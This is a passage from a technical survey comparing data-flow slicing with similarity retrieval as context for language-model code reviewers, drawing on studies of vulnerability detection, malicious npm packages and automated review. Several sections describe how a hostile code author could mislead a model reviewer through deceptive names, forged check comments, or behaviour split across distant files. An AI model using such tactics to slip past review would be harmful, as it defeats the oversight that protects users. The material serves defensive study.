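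A cap on the number of paths can also hide flows. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) gives an algorithm that goes through the sources one by one and stops adding paths at a fixed maximum, so paths from sources late in the list may be left out entirely. A system with such a cap should rank the paths before applying it and tell the reviewer how many were omitted.

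### How much code to show at each step

| What the context includes | What it shows for the token | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Path steps alone | The lines the token passes through | Guards, and anything else in the request |
| Thin slice | Every statement that produces a value in the request | Guards |
| Full slice with control conditions | Also `if job.finished` and the code that sets `job.finished` | Nearby code with no effect on the request |
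| Whole enclosing functions | Everything next to each step | Relevant code in other functions |

Path steps take the least space and work well for a flow that otherwise wouldn't fit in the budget. A thin slice, which keeps only the statements that compute or copy a value, would also show the job's name and status entering the record, but it would leave out a permission check that decides whether the request may run.

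A full slice includes that check and everything that influences it, so the slice can become very large. One compromise is to show each condition on the path without tracing what influences it. Whole functions show error handling and neighbouring operations, which help a reviewer understand what the code is for, but a single long function can use up the budget. A reasonable default is to show short functions whole and slice the long ones.

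In any kind of slice, a missing guard looks the same as one the slicer dropped, so the context should state when the tracer found no condition controlling a sensitive step.

The analyser should copy the code exactly instead of relying on a language model to extract it. *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can omit relevant statements, add irrelevant ones and invent code. In one example, a model renamed the variable `codepoint` to `keta`. The paper reduces such errors by restricting the model's output to tokens that occur in the original code, but the model can still select the wrong statements.

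### Slices for human auditors

Thomé and colleagues had human readers in mind when they built JoanAudit, which prepares slices of Java web applications. For each sink, it computes the chop between the user inputs and that sink, and five filters reduce the code:

- Functions irrelevant to the vulnerabilities under study become stubs, which keep the name and drop the body.
- Functions that the auditors already trust also become stubs.
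- Sinks that no input reaches disappear.
- Paths that pass through a suitable cleaning function disappear.
- The tool repairs some simple vulnerabilities automatically and removes their paths.

Thomé and colleagues tested this on 154 sinks in 43 web programs. The final slices were on average 76% smaller than the unfiltered chops, and an auditor had to read only about 1% of the code. Much of the saving came from removing 115 of the 154 chops completely.

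These filters suit an auditor who trusts the code's authors and is looking for their mistakes. If an author may be hostile, the system should keep any path that passes through a cleaning function and label that function. It should also expand any trusted function that the change edits.

### Evidence from static-analysis warnings

Studies of static-analysis warnings test more directly how context affects a model's judgment. In these studies, a tool reports a possible bug and a language model decides whether the report is correct. *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM4FPM, a system built for this task in C and C++.

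LLM4FPM starts from the line with the warning and slices backward through Joern's graph. In an example from the paper, the slice from the standard graph contained only three lines and missed the variable's declaration, an earlier assignment and the call that supplied an argument. Chen and colleagues therefore added edges from calls to the functions they enter, from arguments to parameters, from `if` and `switch` statements to their branches, and from declarations to uses.

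The slicer also needs the right files. LLM4FPM builds a graph in which file A points to file B if A calls a function or uses a variable defined in B. It groups files that refer to one another in a cycle, then follows the edges from the file with the warning. After a one-time analysis of the project, finding the files for each warning takes at most linear time. The slicer works only on those files and preserves the original line numbers. The input to the model averaged 912 tokens per warning.

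The main test used 7,194 warnings from Juliet, a public collection of artificial test programs, and the model Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Their counts give these rates:

| Context | Overall accuracy | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice across all related files | 98.2% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| All related files, unsliced | 95.2% | 73.1% | 99.1% |
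| Slice of the reported file only | 90.2% | 48.3% | 97.7% |

Overall accuracy shows little of the difference because 85% of the warnings were real bugs. Leaving out related files did more harm than including irrelevant code, although the unsliced files also exceeded the model's context window in 40 cases.

Juliet is an easy test in some respects. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) point out that models may have seen it in training, and that names containing "good" and "bad" may reveal the answers. Chen and colleagues print examples with functions called `CWE121_good` and `CWE369_bad`, so extra files could help partly because they contain more of these names.

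Chen and colleagues checked 50 warnings from eight real projects by hand and confirmed 43 as false alarms, of which LLM4FPM dismissed 37. They confirmed none as real bugs, so, as Deshapriya and colleagues note, the sample can't show whether LLM4FPM would dismiss a real bug. Four of the six errors occurred because Joern couldn't fully parse the file and the slicer fell back to the whole function. Another involved a call through a function pointer, and the last involved a variable that a called function might have changed. Some contexts were still hundreds or thousands of lines long after slicing.

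Deshapriya and colleagues choose a slice of code to suit each warning. Their seven methods range from the reported line alone, through one line above or below it, to slices that follow the syntax tree or data dependences. A warning about a missing comment needs one line, but a warning about code that reaches through one object to use another may need lines from throughout the file. They tested three models on 704 hand-labelled warnings in four datasets. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the datasets.

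They didn't compare these slices with a uniform kind, so the scores don't show whether matching helps. Good context may also not be enough. The first author checked every slice and found no necessary code missing, yet the models were right on only 21 to 26 of 45 warnings about reaching through objects in the web server Apache Tomcat. Most of these warnings concern coding style and the models date from 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about security review today.

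The context a reviewer gets could still depend on the kind of flow. To judge a possible data theft, the reviewer needs the request's contents and destination. The conditions matter more for a weakened permission check. For a fixed shell command, the reviewer may need only the command and whatever triggers it.

### A fixed context or tools for asking

A model can query the graph as it reads instead of receiving a fixed context. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe two research systems: RepoAudit, which follows callers and callees that its model considers critical, and LLMDFA, which explores every path from the sources. Exploring on demand saves work, but the model may skip the function that matters.

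Models have trouble writing the queries. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (2026) attributes this to the size of the query languages and their scarcity in training data. Its analysis of 290 CodeQL security queries found that 73.8% look up patterns in the syntax tree, 70.7% track flows and 49.7% traverse the call graph. A small set of ready-made operations could therefore cover much of the work. *Less Is More* (2026) compares models that write raw Joern queries, fill in a structured form, or act as agents with tools. It recommends the form, which ordinary code converts into a query.

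Lekssays built codebadger, a server that lets a model call Joern's slicing, taint tracking and bounds-check searches as tools. In one case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined an old version of the image library libtiff. It traced a position in a buffer back to an offset that the user controls, then searched for bounds checks and found that they came after the access. A test program confirmed the overflow, which the maintainers had fixed in a later version. The paper has only case studies and doesn't compare the results with those of an agent without the tools. Lekssays also reports that the model sometimes still needed raw queries and got them wrong.

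Other systems make the graph a larger part of the review. In *VulnSAGE* (2026), one agent turns a static-analysis report into a structured claim and another retrieves slices and source code through a Joern service. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) trains a model to query a code property graph, rewarding it for the correct verdict and for evidence that matches the graph. This discourages the model from inventing evidence, but a real flow can't be confirmed if it is missing from the graph.

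Galea Curmi and Wilde compared fixed and on-demand context on about 150 TypeScript files from a production service that forwards requests to language models. The fixed block contained the call graph, inputs, sinks, local data flows and guards. The on-demand version gave the model a shortened graph and a tool for requesting callers, callees and paths. The table shows the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs:

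| Model | Fixed block | Short graph and query tool | Batches in which the model used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 | 70 of 70 |
| Composer-2.5 | 73.5 | 71.0 | Unknown |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 55 of 70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 17.0 | 6 of 64 |

The fixed block did better with every model, though results varied a lot between runs and the difference for Composer-2.5 was tiny. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn against concluding that on-demand retrieval is worse in general. Gemma mostly ignored the tool or called it incorrectly, and GLM mostly requested broad summaries. Newer models may use such tools better. With Composer-2.5 and GLM-5.1, the same prompt without any graph found more than either version (91.5 and 71.5). Those runs cost about three and five times as much as the runs with the fixed block, so the models may have found more because they did more work.

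A review system can always supply the traced path and also give the model tools for follow-up questions. The model then sees the path even if it doesn't search for it, which is a real risk because coding agents rarely search for security concepts. The system should also log the model's queries, so that people can check whether it approved a change without opening a function that the tracer couldn't follow.

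### Stating what the tracer could not resolve

In the four parsing failures that Chen and colleagues describe, the slicer's fallback was a sign that something had gone wrong, and the system could have passed that information to the model. Without it, a model cannot distinguish a complete slice from one that ends where the analysis failed.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a system that makes such gaps explicit. Its model receives code excerpts, the possible targets of each call, the values that reach the call, and a coverage summary for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The model must return a finding for every listed call and can't request more evidence, so it is instructed to state what is missing.

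A reviewer's context should list calls with unknown targets, functions without source code, files that failed to parse, and any time or path limits that the search reached. Each entry needs a location. A large project may have thousands of these gaps, so the context should include only those that a value from the change might reach. In the token example, the unknown function in `archive.py` belongs on the list because it receives the token.

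### When the tracer finds no path

An empty slice should appear in the context as "no path found", never as "safe", along with the sources and sinks that the tracer searched for. JoanAudit treats a sink that no input reaches as harmless, which makes sense for injection flaws if the graph and the list of inputs are complete. In a review of possibly malicious code, the graph may lack an edge, the list of sinks may be incomplete, or the harmful operation may need no input.

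Suppose that one change in 100 is harmful, that the tracer finds a path in 80% of harmful changes, and that it finds none in 90% of harmless ones. These figures are invented. After an empty result, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.2}{0.01\times0.2+0.99\times0.9}\approx0.0022$$

or about one in 450. That is much better than one in 100, but it isn't zero. If the tracer found a path in only 20% of harmful changes, perhaps because their authors had disguised the flow, the probability would be about one in 110, and the empty result would tell the reviewer almost nothing.

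An empty slice should therefore trigger another check. The system can search for partial paths, compare capabilities before and after the change, and give the reviewer the whole changed functions with their direct callers and callees. It should also monitor how often slices are empty, because a sudden rise across many changes probably means that the build or the tracer's configuration has broken.

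### Names and comments inside a slice

The analyser chooses which code to show, but the code's author wrote the names and comments in it. A function called `remove_secrets` may remove nothing, and a comment may describe a check that doesn't exist. Galea Curmi and Wilde's system labels some conditions as guards and gives the model a related task, such as verifying that a condition blocks a dangerous request. This is safer than presenting the label as a fact.

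The system should keep its notes outside the code, as in the context above. If it wrote them as comments, the code's author could add a comment in the same style claiming that a step had passed a check.

To test how much the author's wording affects a verdict, the system can remove the comments from the code, give the project's own functions and variables neutral names, and run the review again. It should keep the names of library functions and environment variables, because the reviewer needs the information in them. If the verdict changes, a person should read the code, because the model may have relied on the author's description of it.

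## Measured comparisons with similarity retrieval

The most direct comparison of traced context with similarity retrieval measures how securely models write code. Yu and colleagues gave six models the same programming tasks with different selections of repository code, then attacked the resulting programs. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, includes no reviewer or hostile author, so it bears on code review only indirectly. It is still the best evidence available, because only the context changes between conditions and several conditions use similarity retrieval.

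### How CASE-Bench works

CASE-Bench has 145 tasks drawn from 144 published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, covering seven programming languages and 28 types of weakness. For each task, the researchers took the last vulnerable version of the project, removed the code that the fix later changed, and described what that code should do without mentioning any attack or defence. The model has to write the missing code from that description, the rest of the file and whatever context a retrieval method supplies.

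The researchers then build the result, run functional tests and launch a real exploit against it. Code counts as secure only if it passes every test and the exploit has no effect. Code that passes the tests but can be exploited is labelled "correct but exploitable". The exploits worked on all 145 vulnerable versions and failed on all 145 fixed ones. A model could not score well by writing code that refused every request, because such code failed the tests.

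Yu and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing context. Eleven of them aim to make the program work, for example by retrieving similar code, following imports or letting a coding agent pick. The other two aim at security. One of these adds general advice mined from vulnerability databases, and the other, called source-to-sink, traces data flow in five steps:

1. Anchor on the missing region. The sources are untrusted values that reach its inputs, and the sinks are sensitive operations reachable from the code that uses its result.
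2. Collect the paths between them within two steps of the call graph, along with the guards that decide whether execution reaches the sink.
3. In web applications, link each request handler to the forms that call it. Recognise guards by their effect, such as an early exit after a failed permission check, so that nobody has to list the project's own checking functions.
4. Put the shortest paths first. For each path, give the guards and then the units in the order in which the value moves, up to 8,000 tokens.
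5. If there is no path, supply nothing, which leaves the model with the target file alone.

The method uses the general lists of sources and sinks in CodeQL and Joern, and never the queries written for the vulnerability in question.

### What the models wrote

Each model attempted every task three times under each condition. The table gives the averages for the most relevant ones.

| Context added to the target file | Average tokens | Secure | Correct but exploitable |
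|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| BM25 | 7,900 | 11.5% | 48.8% |
| Hybrid similarity (words and embeddings) | 7,800 | 15.4% | 46.5% |
| Code picked by Claude Code | 7,200 | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| General security knowledge | 7,500 | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Source-to-sink | 4,100 | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| As much of the repository as fits in 128,000 tokens | 118,000 | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| Reference context marked by experts | 2,700 | 24.8% | 37.5% |

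Automatically traced source-to-sink context performed best of the 13 methods and used about half as many tokens as similarity retrieval. It scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the target file alone, about 45% of the 12.2-point gain from a reference context containing only the safeguards and source-to-sink path that experts marked for each task. Even with the reference context, three in four attempts failed to produce secure code.

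Of the 13 methods, only source-to-sink differed significantly from the target file alone after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.006). This does not establish that source-to-sink beats similarity retrieval, because the researchers planned no test between the two. Source-to-sink leads the hybrid method by 2.7 points, and their 95% intervals (14.4% to 22.1% and 11.9% to 19.2%) overlap heavily. Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether methods differ when both attempt the same tasks, but 2.7 points is also well below 5.6 points, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. Source-to-sink leads BM25 by 6.6 points.

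Two controls tested whether any security-themed text would have helped. A general instruction to write secure code produced 13.9% secure results, and security code from an unrelated project produced 12.9%. Source-to-sink scored 4.2 and 5.2 points higher, but neither difference was significant after correction. Both differences are again smaller than the study could reliably detect, so the tests cannot settle the question.

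### The guards did most of the work

Editing the context gives better evidence that its content mattered. With three of the models, Yu and colleagues removed the guards from the source-to-sink slices and left the rest of the slices unchanged. The gain over giving the model only the target file fell from 6.0 points to 1.2, so about four-fifths of the benefit came from the guards.

A review system that passes on the steps of a CodeQL path without the surrounding guard conditions would therefore omit what helped most in this experiment, although guards probably matter less for judging theft.

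Removing one kind of safeguard from the reference context lowered the share of secure code by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Replacing it with irrelevant code of the same length produced nearly the same loss, which rules out length as the explanation. Adding the missing safeguards to the context Claude Code had picked raised the share by 5.9 points.

Bad examples did as much harm as missing safeguards. Inserting one piece of project code with the same weakness raised the rate of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still in the context. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. Similarity retrieval is especially prone to this problem because related code that hasn't been fixed closely resembles the code being written. When the hybrid method's token limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000, the share of contexts containing such an example rose from 41% to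 90%, and the share of secure results fell from 16.6% to 14.6%. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by comparing a change with older code that has the same fault and concluding that the change follows the project's conventions.

Better context also shifted failures toward the model's use of what was retrieved. In 10.7% of attempts with the eleven general methods, the model ignored or misapplied a safeguard that was present. With the two security methods, it did so in 21.3% of attempts. As retrieval improves, this can become the main obstacle.

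### Results by type of weakness

The share of secure code varied a great deal between types of weakness:

| Weakness | Tasks | Target file alone | Picked by Claude Code | Source-to-sink | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 16.2% | 21.4% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection | 42 | 13.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| Access control | 25 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Other | 13 | 12.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 20.9% |

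Tracing helped most with access control. For memory safety, it helped slightly less than Claude Code's selection. Many memory errors need only a standard check, such as a bound on a length, which a model can supply without seeing much of the project. A permission rule may exist in only one place in the project, so a model may need to see that code to apply the rule.

The researchers also sorted the tasks by how much a secure solution depends on the repository. Source-to-sink and Claude Code's selection performed about equally on the 108 tasks where a generic check or a project function was enough. On the 37 tasks that needed a rule specific to the repository, source-to-sink gained 7.4 points and Claude Code's selection gained 0.8. When the differences are weighted by number of tasks, those 37 tasks account for about 93% of source-to-sink's overall lead. A team whose code has few such rules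 should expect much less benefit from tracing.

In the OpenEMR case from the first section, a missing permission check let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. Each condition had 18 attempts. The target file alone produced no secure attempts, and none of the general methods produced more than three. Claude Code produced three; it retrieved the one file that contained the check, but ranked it below sibling pages without one. General security advice produced one, because most attempts checked only for a login or required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians.

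Source-to-sink retrieval followed the request from its form to the database write and found the permission check. The model produced six secure attempts with this context and twelve with the reference context. In four of the other attempts with the reference context, the model checked the permission too late, after the program had processed the request.

### Agents that search for themselves

Yu and colleagues also let coding agents explore the repositories freely. The agents read 16 to 26 times as many tokens as fit in an 8,000-token context, yet missed the relevant safeguard in most runs. When the repository contained an insecure example, they came across it in 43% to 51% of runs. Between 16.1% and 18.4% of their code was secure, within 1.3 points of the best general retrieval method with the same model. An agent run cost about a dollar, while retrieval cost less than ten cents.

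Runs in which the agent saw and used the safeguard produced secure code 34.5% of the time. The rate was 15.8% when the agent saw it but did not use it, and 12.7% when the agent never saw it. The runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the agent may have found the safeguard more often on easier tasks.

For a review system, the results support including guards and checking retrieved examples for the fault in question. They provide little evidence about planted behaviour because every vulnerability was accidental, and the researchers excluded fixes that changed more than ten files and flaws that did not span a coherent region. The method searches only two calls away and prefers short paths, which is reasonable for mistakes but risky when an author may have deliberately placed the relevant code farther away.

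### Slices of malicious npm packages

Nguyen and colleagues did test malicious code. They gave a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, three versions of each npm package: taint slices, control-flow slices, and the whole package cut into 500-token pieces. The model scored each slice or piece from 0 to 1, and they classified a package as malicious if any score was at least 0.8.

The taint slices connect sources to sinks, using the list of 256 functions mentioned earlier. Half of those functions are both sources and sinks. Another 57 gather information and are only sources. The remaining 71 are only sinks: 21 run programs or code, 29 delete files or stop processes, 19 encode or decode data, and two start parallel workers.

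Slicing cut the average input from 162,920 tokens to 403. A few very large packages dominate that average, and the median fell less, from 3,594 to 228. The slices kept 73.7% of the lines with sensitive calls in malicious packages and 9.4% in harmless ones.

| Input | Recall | Precision | Reported accuracy | Recomputed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint slices | 72.9% | 96.2% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
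| Control-flow slices | 60.5% | 96.0% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| 500-token pieces | 55.5% | 87.1% | 75.4% | 69.8% |

The reported accuracies do not follow from the other figures. The test set had 1,453 malicious and 1,084 harmless packages. With recall *R*, precision *P*, *M* malicious packages and *B* harmless ones, accuracy must be

$$\frac{RM+B-RM\,\frac{1-P}{P}}{M+B}$$

For taint slices, that means about 1,059 malicious packages caught and 41 false alarms, which gives 82.8%. Taint slicing still ranks first in the recomputed figures, and its lead over plain splitting grows from 11.6 points to 13.0.

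The most informative comparison is with control-flow slices. Both kinds of slice are short, averaging 379 and 403 tokens, so brevity alone cannot explain why tracking the data raised recall by 12 points. Plain splitting is a weaker baseline because it gives the model all the code in fragments that separate related parts. It also retrieves nothing by similarity, so the experiment doesn't show whether taint slices work better than code retrieved that way.

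A larger problem is that all these figures leave out packages where the slicer returned nothing, for reasons including code generated at run time and a three-minute time limit. Only 1,453 of 2,600 malicious packages gave a non-empty slice. If the other 1,147 count as missed, recall falls from 72.9% to about 41%.

Plain splitting can process the packages with empty slices, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't report how well it does on them. On the packages that both methods handled, splitting caught about 252 fewer than taint slicing. It would overtake taint slicing on the full set if it caught 22% of the packages with empty slices. Nguyen and colleagues recommend another check for those packages.

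An empty slice is only weak evidence that a package is harmless. By the same counts, the slicer returned nothing for 44% of malicious packages and 67% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an empty result multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by 0.44/0.67, or about 0.66. A package with even odds before the analysis would still have a 40% chance of being malicious.

### Slices in an industrial review system

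Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested slicing on real code review at a company with a large video service. They collected 45 faults in C++ code that had cost the company money, traced each to the change that introduced it, and had models review that change. They counted a fault as caught if any of the model's comments identified it.

The comparison covered four contexts: the diff alone, the smallest function that contains the change, "left flow" and "full flow". Left flow follows the variables that the changed lines assign. Full flow also follows the values those lines use and adds the signatures of the functions they call. Both slices follow data around the change but don't search for a sensitive sink.

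The table shows how many of the 45 faults Llama 3.1 405B caught. The first column averages three runs of a single reviewer. For the second, another model call merged and filtered the comments of three reviewers. For the third, a validator removed comments it classified as wrong or trivial.

| Context | One reviewer, all comments | Three reviewers, merged | After validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 10.7 | 6 | 5 |
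| Enclosing function | 14.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Left flow | 16.7 | 14 | 9 |
| Full flow | 17.7 | 14 | 9 |

Flow slices led at every stage, although the final lead was only four faults. In each of the three single-reviewer runs, left flow yielded at least 15 faults, compared with at most 13 for the diff. The enclosing function yielded 12 to 16, which overlaps with left flow.

The results differed by kind of fault. After validation, each flow slice exposed eight of the 31 faults that the company classed as security errors, compared with five for the diff and one for the enclosing function. Of the 12 logic errors, the enclosing function exposed four, each flow slice one, and the diff none. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that a reviewer needs surrounding code to understand what a function is meant to do. Almost every kind of context exposed some fault that the others missed, which is a reason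 to combine them.

Other parts of the system affected the results about as much as the slices did. With left flow and merged comments, the reviewers caught 14 faults when each line of code had its line number, but only eight without the numbers. The validator reduced the average share of false alarms from 88% to 75%, but it also discarded five correct catches. The false-alarm measure is strict because it counts any comment that misses the recorded fault, even if the comment points out another real problem.

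Lu and colleagues did not include similarity retrieval. Their results favour following data flow over showing the diff or one function, but they come from accidental faults at one company and models that are now old.

### Context for program repair

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026), a larger study, looks less favourable to slicing at first. It tested GPT-5-mini on 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of problems in Python projects. The study tried 61 combinations of files, functions and lines, with one attempt per bug per combination. In every combination except a baseline without code, the model received the files that the developers changed in the real fix.

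Without any code, the model fixed 18 bugs. With only the correct files, it fixed 281. The best combination, in which a model had chosen extra files and functions and the prompt marked the exact faulty lines, fixed 317. The choice of extra files had a consistent effect, as these averages over 20 combinations each show:

| Files supplied | Average number of files | Bugs fixed, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
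| Only the files in the real fix | 1.3 | 291 |
| Also files linked to them by imports | 18.1 | 295 |
| Also files chosen by a model | 8.5 | 305 |

Files chosen by a model beat files found through imports in 17 of the 20 matched pairs, and the model chose fewer than half as many. However, its instructions for choosing files included the location of the real fix, which a reviewer would not know. Imports are also a crude form of structure, because they connect a file to everything it might use, whether or not any relevant value passes between them.

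At the function level, call-graph expansion averaged 297 fixes and selection by a model averaged 301. At the line level, Sepidband and colleagues conclude that slicing often hurts. Over 12 matched combinations, their results average 294 fixes with slices and 298 with the faulty lines alone, but with single attempts this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The prompt in this experiment already contained the whole faulty file, so the slices did not select any code. They only listed additional line numbers in that file as possibly relevant. The study therefore shows that highlighting more lines is of little use to a model that already has the file and the exact location of the bug. A reviewer has no bug report or marked line, and needs the slice to find code in other files.

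### Comparisons on review tasks

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* comes closest to a direct comparison in code review, using 1,438 changes to Go projects. It compares three kinds of context: the enclosing function, the definitions and uses of every name in the changed lines, and similar code from other files in the same commit. A comment counts as successful if a second model, acting on it, makes exactly the change the developer made after human review.

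With no added context, 21.8% of the changes received a successful comment. Adding the enclosing function and similar code raised this to 25.6%, the best result for any combination of contexts. Also adding definitions and uses brought no further gain. Comments by human reviewers reached 36.1% on the same measure, so the test leaves limited room for improvement.

One success involved a new test function that called an outdated version of an interface. Similar code from the same commit used the newer version, and the model detected the inconsistency. Data-flow tracing can't be expected to find that similar code, because no value passes between the two functions. But definitions and uses are different from taint paths, and the search covered only a few files closely related to the change. In the token program, the author changed only `records.py`, so a search of the same commit would find nothing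 in `reporting.py`.

Other studies test similarity retrieval without comparing it to data-flow selection. In a failure analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that context retrieved by BM25 or embeddings often had little to do with the problem in the diff. In those cases, the model caught mostly spelling and style errors, as it would have without retrieval. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) compares BM25 with the files known to have changed.

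Using code structure to choose context doesn't always help. In Kumar's experiment, context chosen through the syntax tree and import graph made reviews worse. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) adds callers and callees to the function being examined and finds no consistent gain in accuracy, with effects that differ between models. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) combines structure with similarity, using word similarity to pick five callers and callees, and compares this with an agent that requests them as needed. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, the agent was better than a plain model at judging matched pairs of functions, but the simpler systems often had higher F1 scores.

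Galea Curmi and Wilde's own experiment also had a condition that retrieved text by its words. It searched documentation, configuration and deployment files, and supplied no call graph or data flow. The table compares it with a block that CodeQL built from calls, sources and sinks, in average confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs:

| Model | Same prompt, no context | Documents and configuration | CodeQL block |
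|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | 31.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 17.5 | 25.5 |

The CodeQL block produced better results than the retrieved documents with three models, but worse results with the strongest, GPT-5.5. Only Gemma, the smallest, did better with the block than with no context. For Composer-2.5 and GLM-5.1, the runs without context again cost much more, which may partly explain why those runs did better. The test scanned a whole service for accidental vulnerabilities, and its document search is a poor substitute for retrieving similar code. Still, a team with a strong reviewer should test whether a traced block helps before committing to maintain one.

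### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares how many harmful changes the same reviewer catches in the same set of changes when given taint paths and when given similar code. CASE-Bench includes both kinds of context but tests writing rather than reviewing. Nguyen and colleagues use malicious code and Lu and colleagues use real reviews, but neither study includes similarity retrieval. None of the studies tests a reviewer on behaviour that an author deliberately spread across a repository.

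The missing experiment would use one set of changes, some harmless and some with harmful behaviour split between the change and existing code. The same model would review each change several times, with the diff alone, with similar code, with taint paths and guards, and with a mixture of similar code and taint paths. Any context added to the diff would have the same token limit, and changes with an empty slice would still be counted. Another condition should add irrelevant code of equal length, and a final one should add the complete path, assembled by hand as suggested in the first section.

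Forty-five faults would be too few to compare similarity retrieval with taint tracking. Suppose the reviewer catches 50% of harmful changes when shown similar code and 60% when shown taint paths, and that the two contexts lead to different outcomes on 30% of the changes. Detecting the 10-point difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 230 harmful changes. The test needs harmless changes just as much, because a context full of credentials and network calls could make a reviewer suspicious of everything.

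## Recovering behaviour split across distant units

Data-flow tracing can connect the parts of a behaviour that an author has spread across distant code, if those parts exchange values through steps the tracer can resolve. No study found so far has tested this with a reviewer model on deliberately split code, so the case for tracing rests on how it works and on measurements from accidental vulnerabilities and known malware.

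### The argument for tracing

In the token program, the edge from `build_record` to `send_report` doesn't depend on the functions' names or how far apart they are in the repository. Similarity retrieval also mostly ignores file distance, but it depends on wording, which the author controls.

The parts of a split behaviour usually have to pass data to each other through a return value, a shared object, a file or a message. RogueOne relies on this when it looks for new flows in an update. However, the tracer can connect the parts only if it recognises every step between them.

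### A simple model of both methods

Suppose a reviewer needs *k* units to recognise a behaviour, and similarity retrieval finds each one with probability *r*. Suppose also that the path through those units has *h* edges, and that the tracer resolves each edge with probability *e*. If all these events are independent,

$$P(\text{all units retrieved})=r^k\qquad P(\text{path completed})=e^h$$

The values below are illustrations, not measurements.

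| Method | Chance per step | Steps | Chance of a complete result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity retrieval | *r* = 0.6 | *k* = 4 | 13% |
| Tracing, most edges resolved | *e* = 0.95 | *h* = 6 | 74% |
| Tracing, more edges missing | *e* = 0.8 | *h* = 6 | 26% |

A path has more edges than units because a value often takes several steps inside one unit. With these numbers, tracing does better than retrieval whenever *e* is above 0.6^(4/6), or about 0.71. If one of the four units is the change itself, retrieval has to find only the other three, and its chance of finding them all rises to 22%. Tracing also becomes less likely to succeed as paths get longer. At *e* = 0.95, tracing a path of 40 edges has the same 13% chance of success as retrieving all four units.

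The independence assumption is doubtful for both methods. If a project names things consistently, a query that finds one of the units will tend to find the others, and the chance of finding all four could approach 60%. But if one unit is disguised so that retrieval never finds it, and retrieval finds each of the other three 80% of the time, the average is still 60% while the chance of finding all four is zero.

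Tracing errors also follow patterns. A tracer that can't follow values through a particular queue will fail there every time. It might resolve 95% of the edges in a repository and still miss a path that a hostile author built, because a single edge from the other 5% is enough to break the trace. A value of *e* measured on ordinary code therefore probably overstates how well the tracer would do against an attacker.

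Partial paths help to make up for this. If one of the six edges is missing, a forward search from the source and a backward search from the sink can still recover the code on both sides of the gap. With *e* = 0.8, the chance of at most one missing edge is

$$0.8^6+6\times0.8^5\times0.2\approx0.66$$

compared with 26% for a complete path. Retrieval finds at least three of the four units 48% of the time, but nothing in three similar snippets tells the reviewer that a fourth exists. A broken trace ends at a particular line, where the system can try another method, such as asking a model which function probably receives the value. If that repairs half of the missing edges, *e* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the chance of a complete path doubles to 53%. ProfMal, a detector described in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, runs the package to resolve calls that static analysis cannot.

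The closest measured equivalent of *r^k* comes from vulnerability detectors that judge each function separately. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) counts a vulnerability as found only if the detector flags every function involved. ReVeal found 92% of single-function vulnerabilities and 77% of multi-function ones, while LineVul found 88% and 62%. Independent errors would produce drops of about this size if each multi-function vulnerability involved three or four functions. DeepWukong, which judges slices, fell only from 92% to 91% on its own partly synthetic data, but on the ReVeal and LineVul datasets its drops were similar to theirs.

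### How limits bring distance back

A tracer that stops after a fixed number of calls can miss behaviour that continues in more distant functions. *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that analyses a function and the functions it calls, down to three layers by default. The limit is based on *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied C and C++ programs and found that vulnerabilities that crossed functions involved 2.8 functions on average.

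An average is a poor basis for a cut-off, since division-by-zero flaws in the same study involved 5.2. A search that only follows calls downward would also miss the failure in about a quarter of the cross-function cases, where it occurred in a function that called the faulty one, directly or indirectly. In the token program, such a search from `build_record` would find `load_token` but not `send_report`.

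Systems set these limits because call graphs branch. If every function has five neighbours, three hops reach up to 155 functions and six hops reach up to 19,530. Data flow branches less because the search continues only into code that receives the value, so a system can follow more hops along data-flow edges. It should also log every trace that stops at the limit while the value is still in use, and extend the traces that carry credentials.

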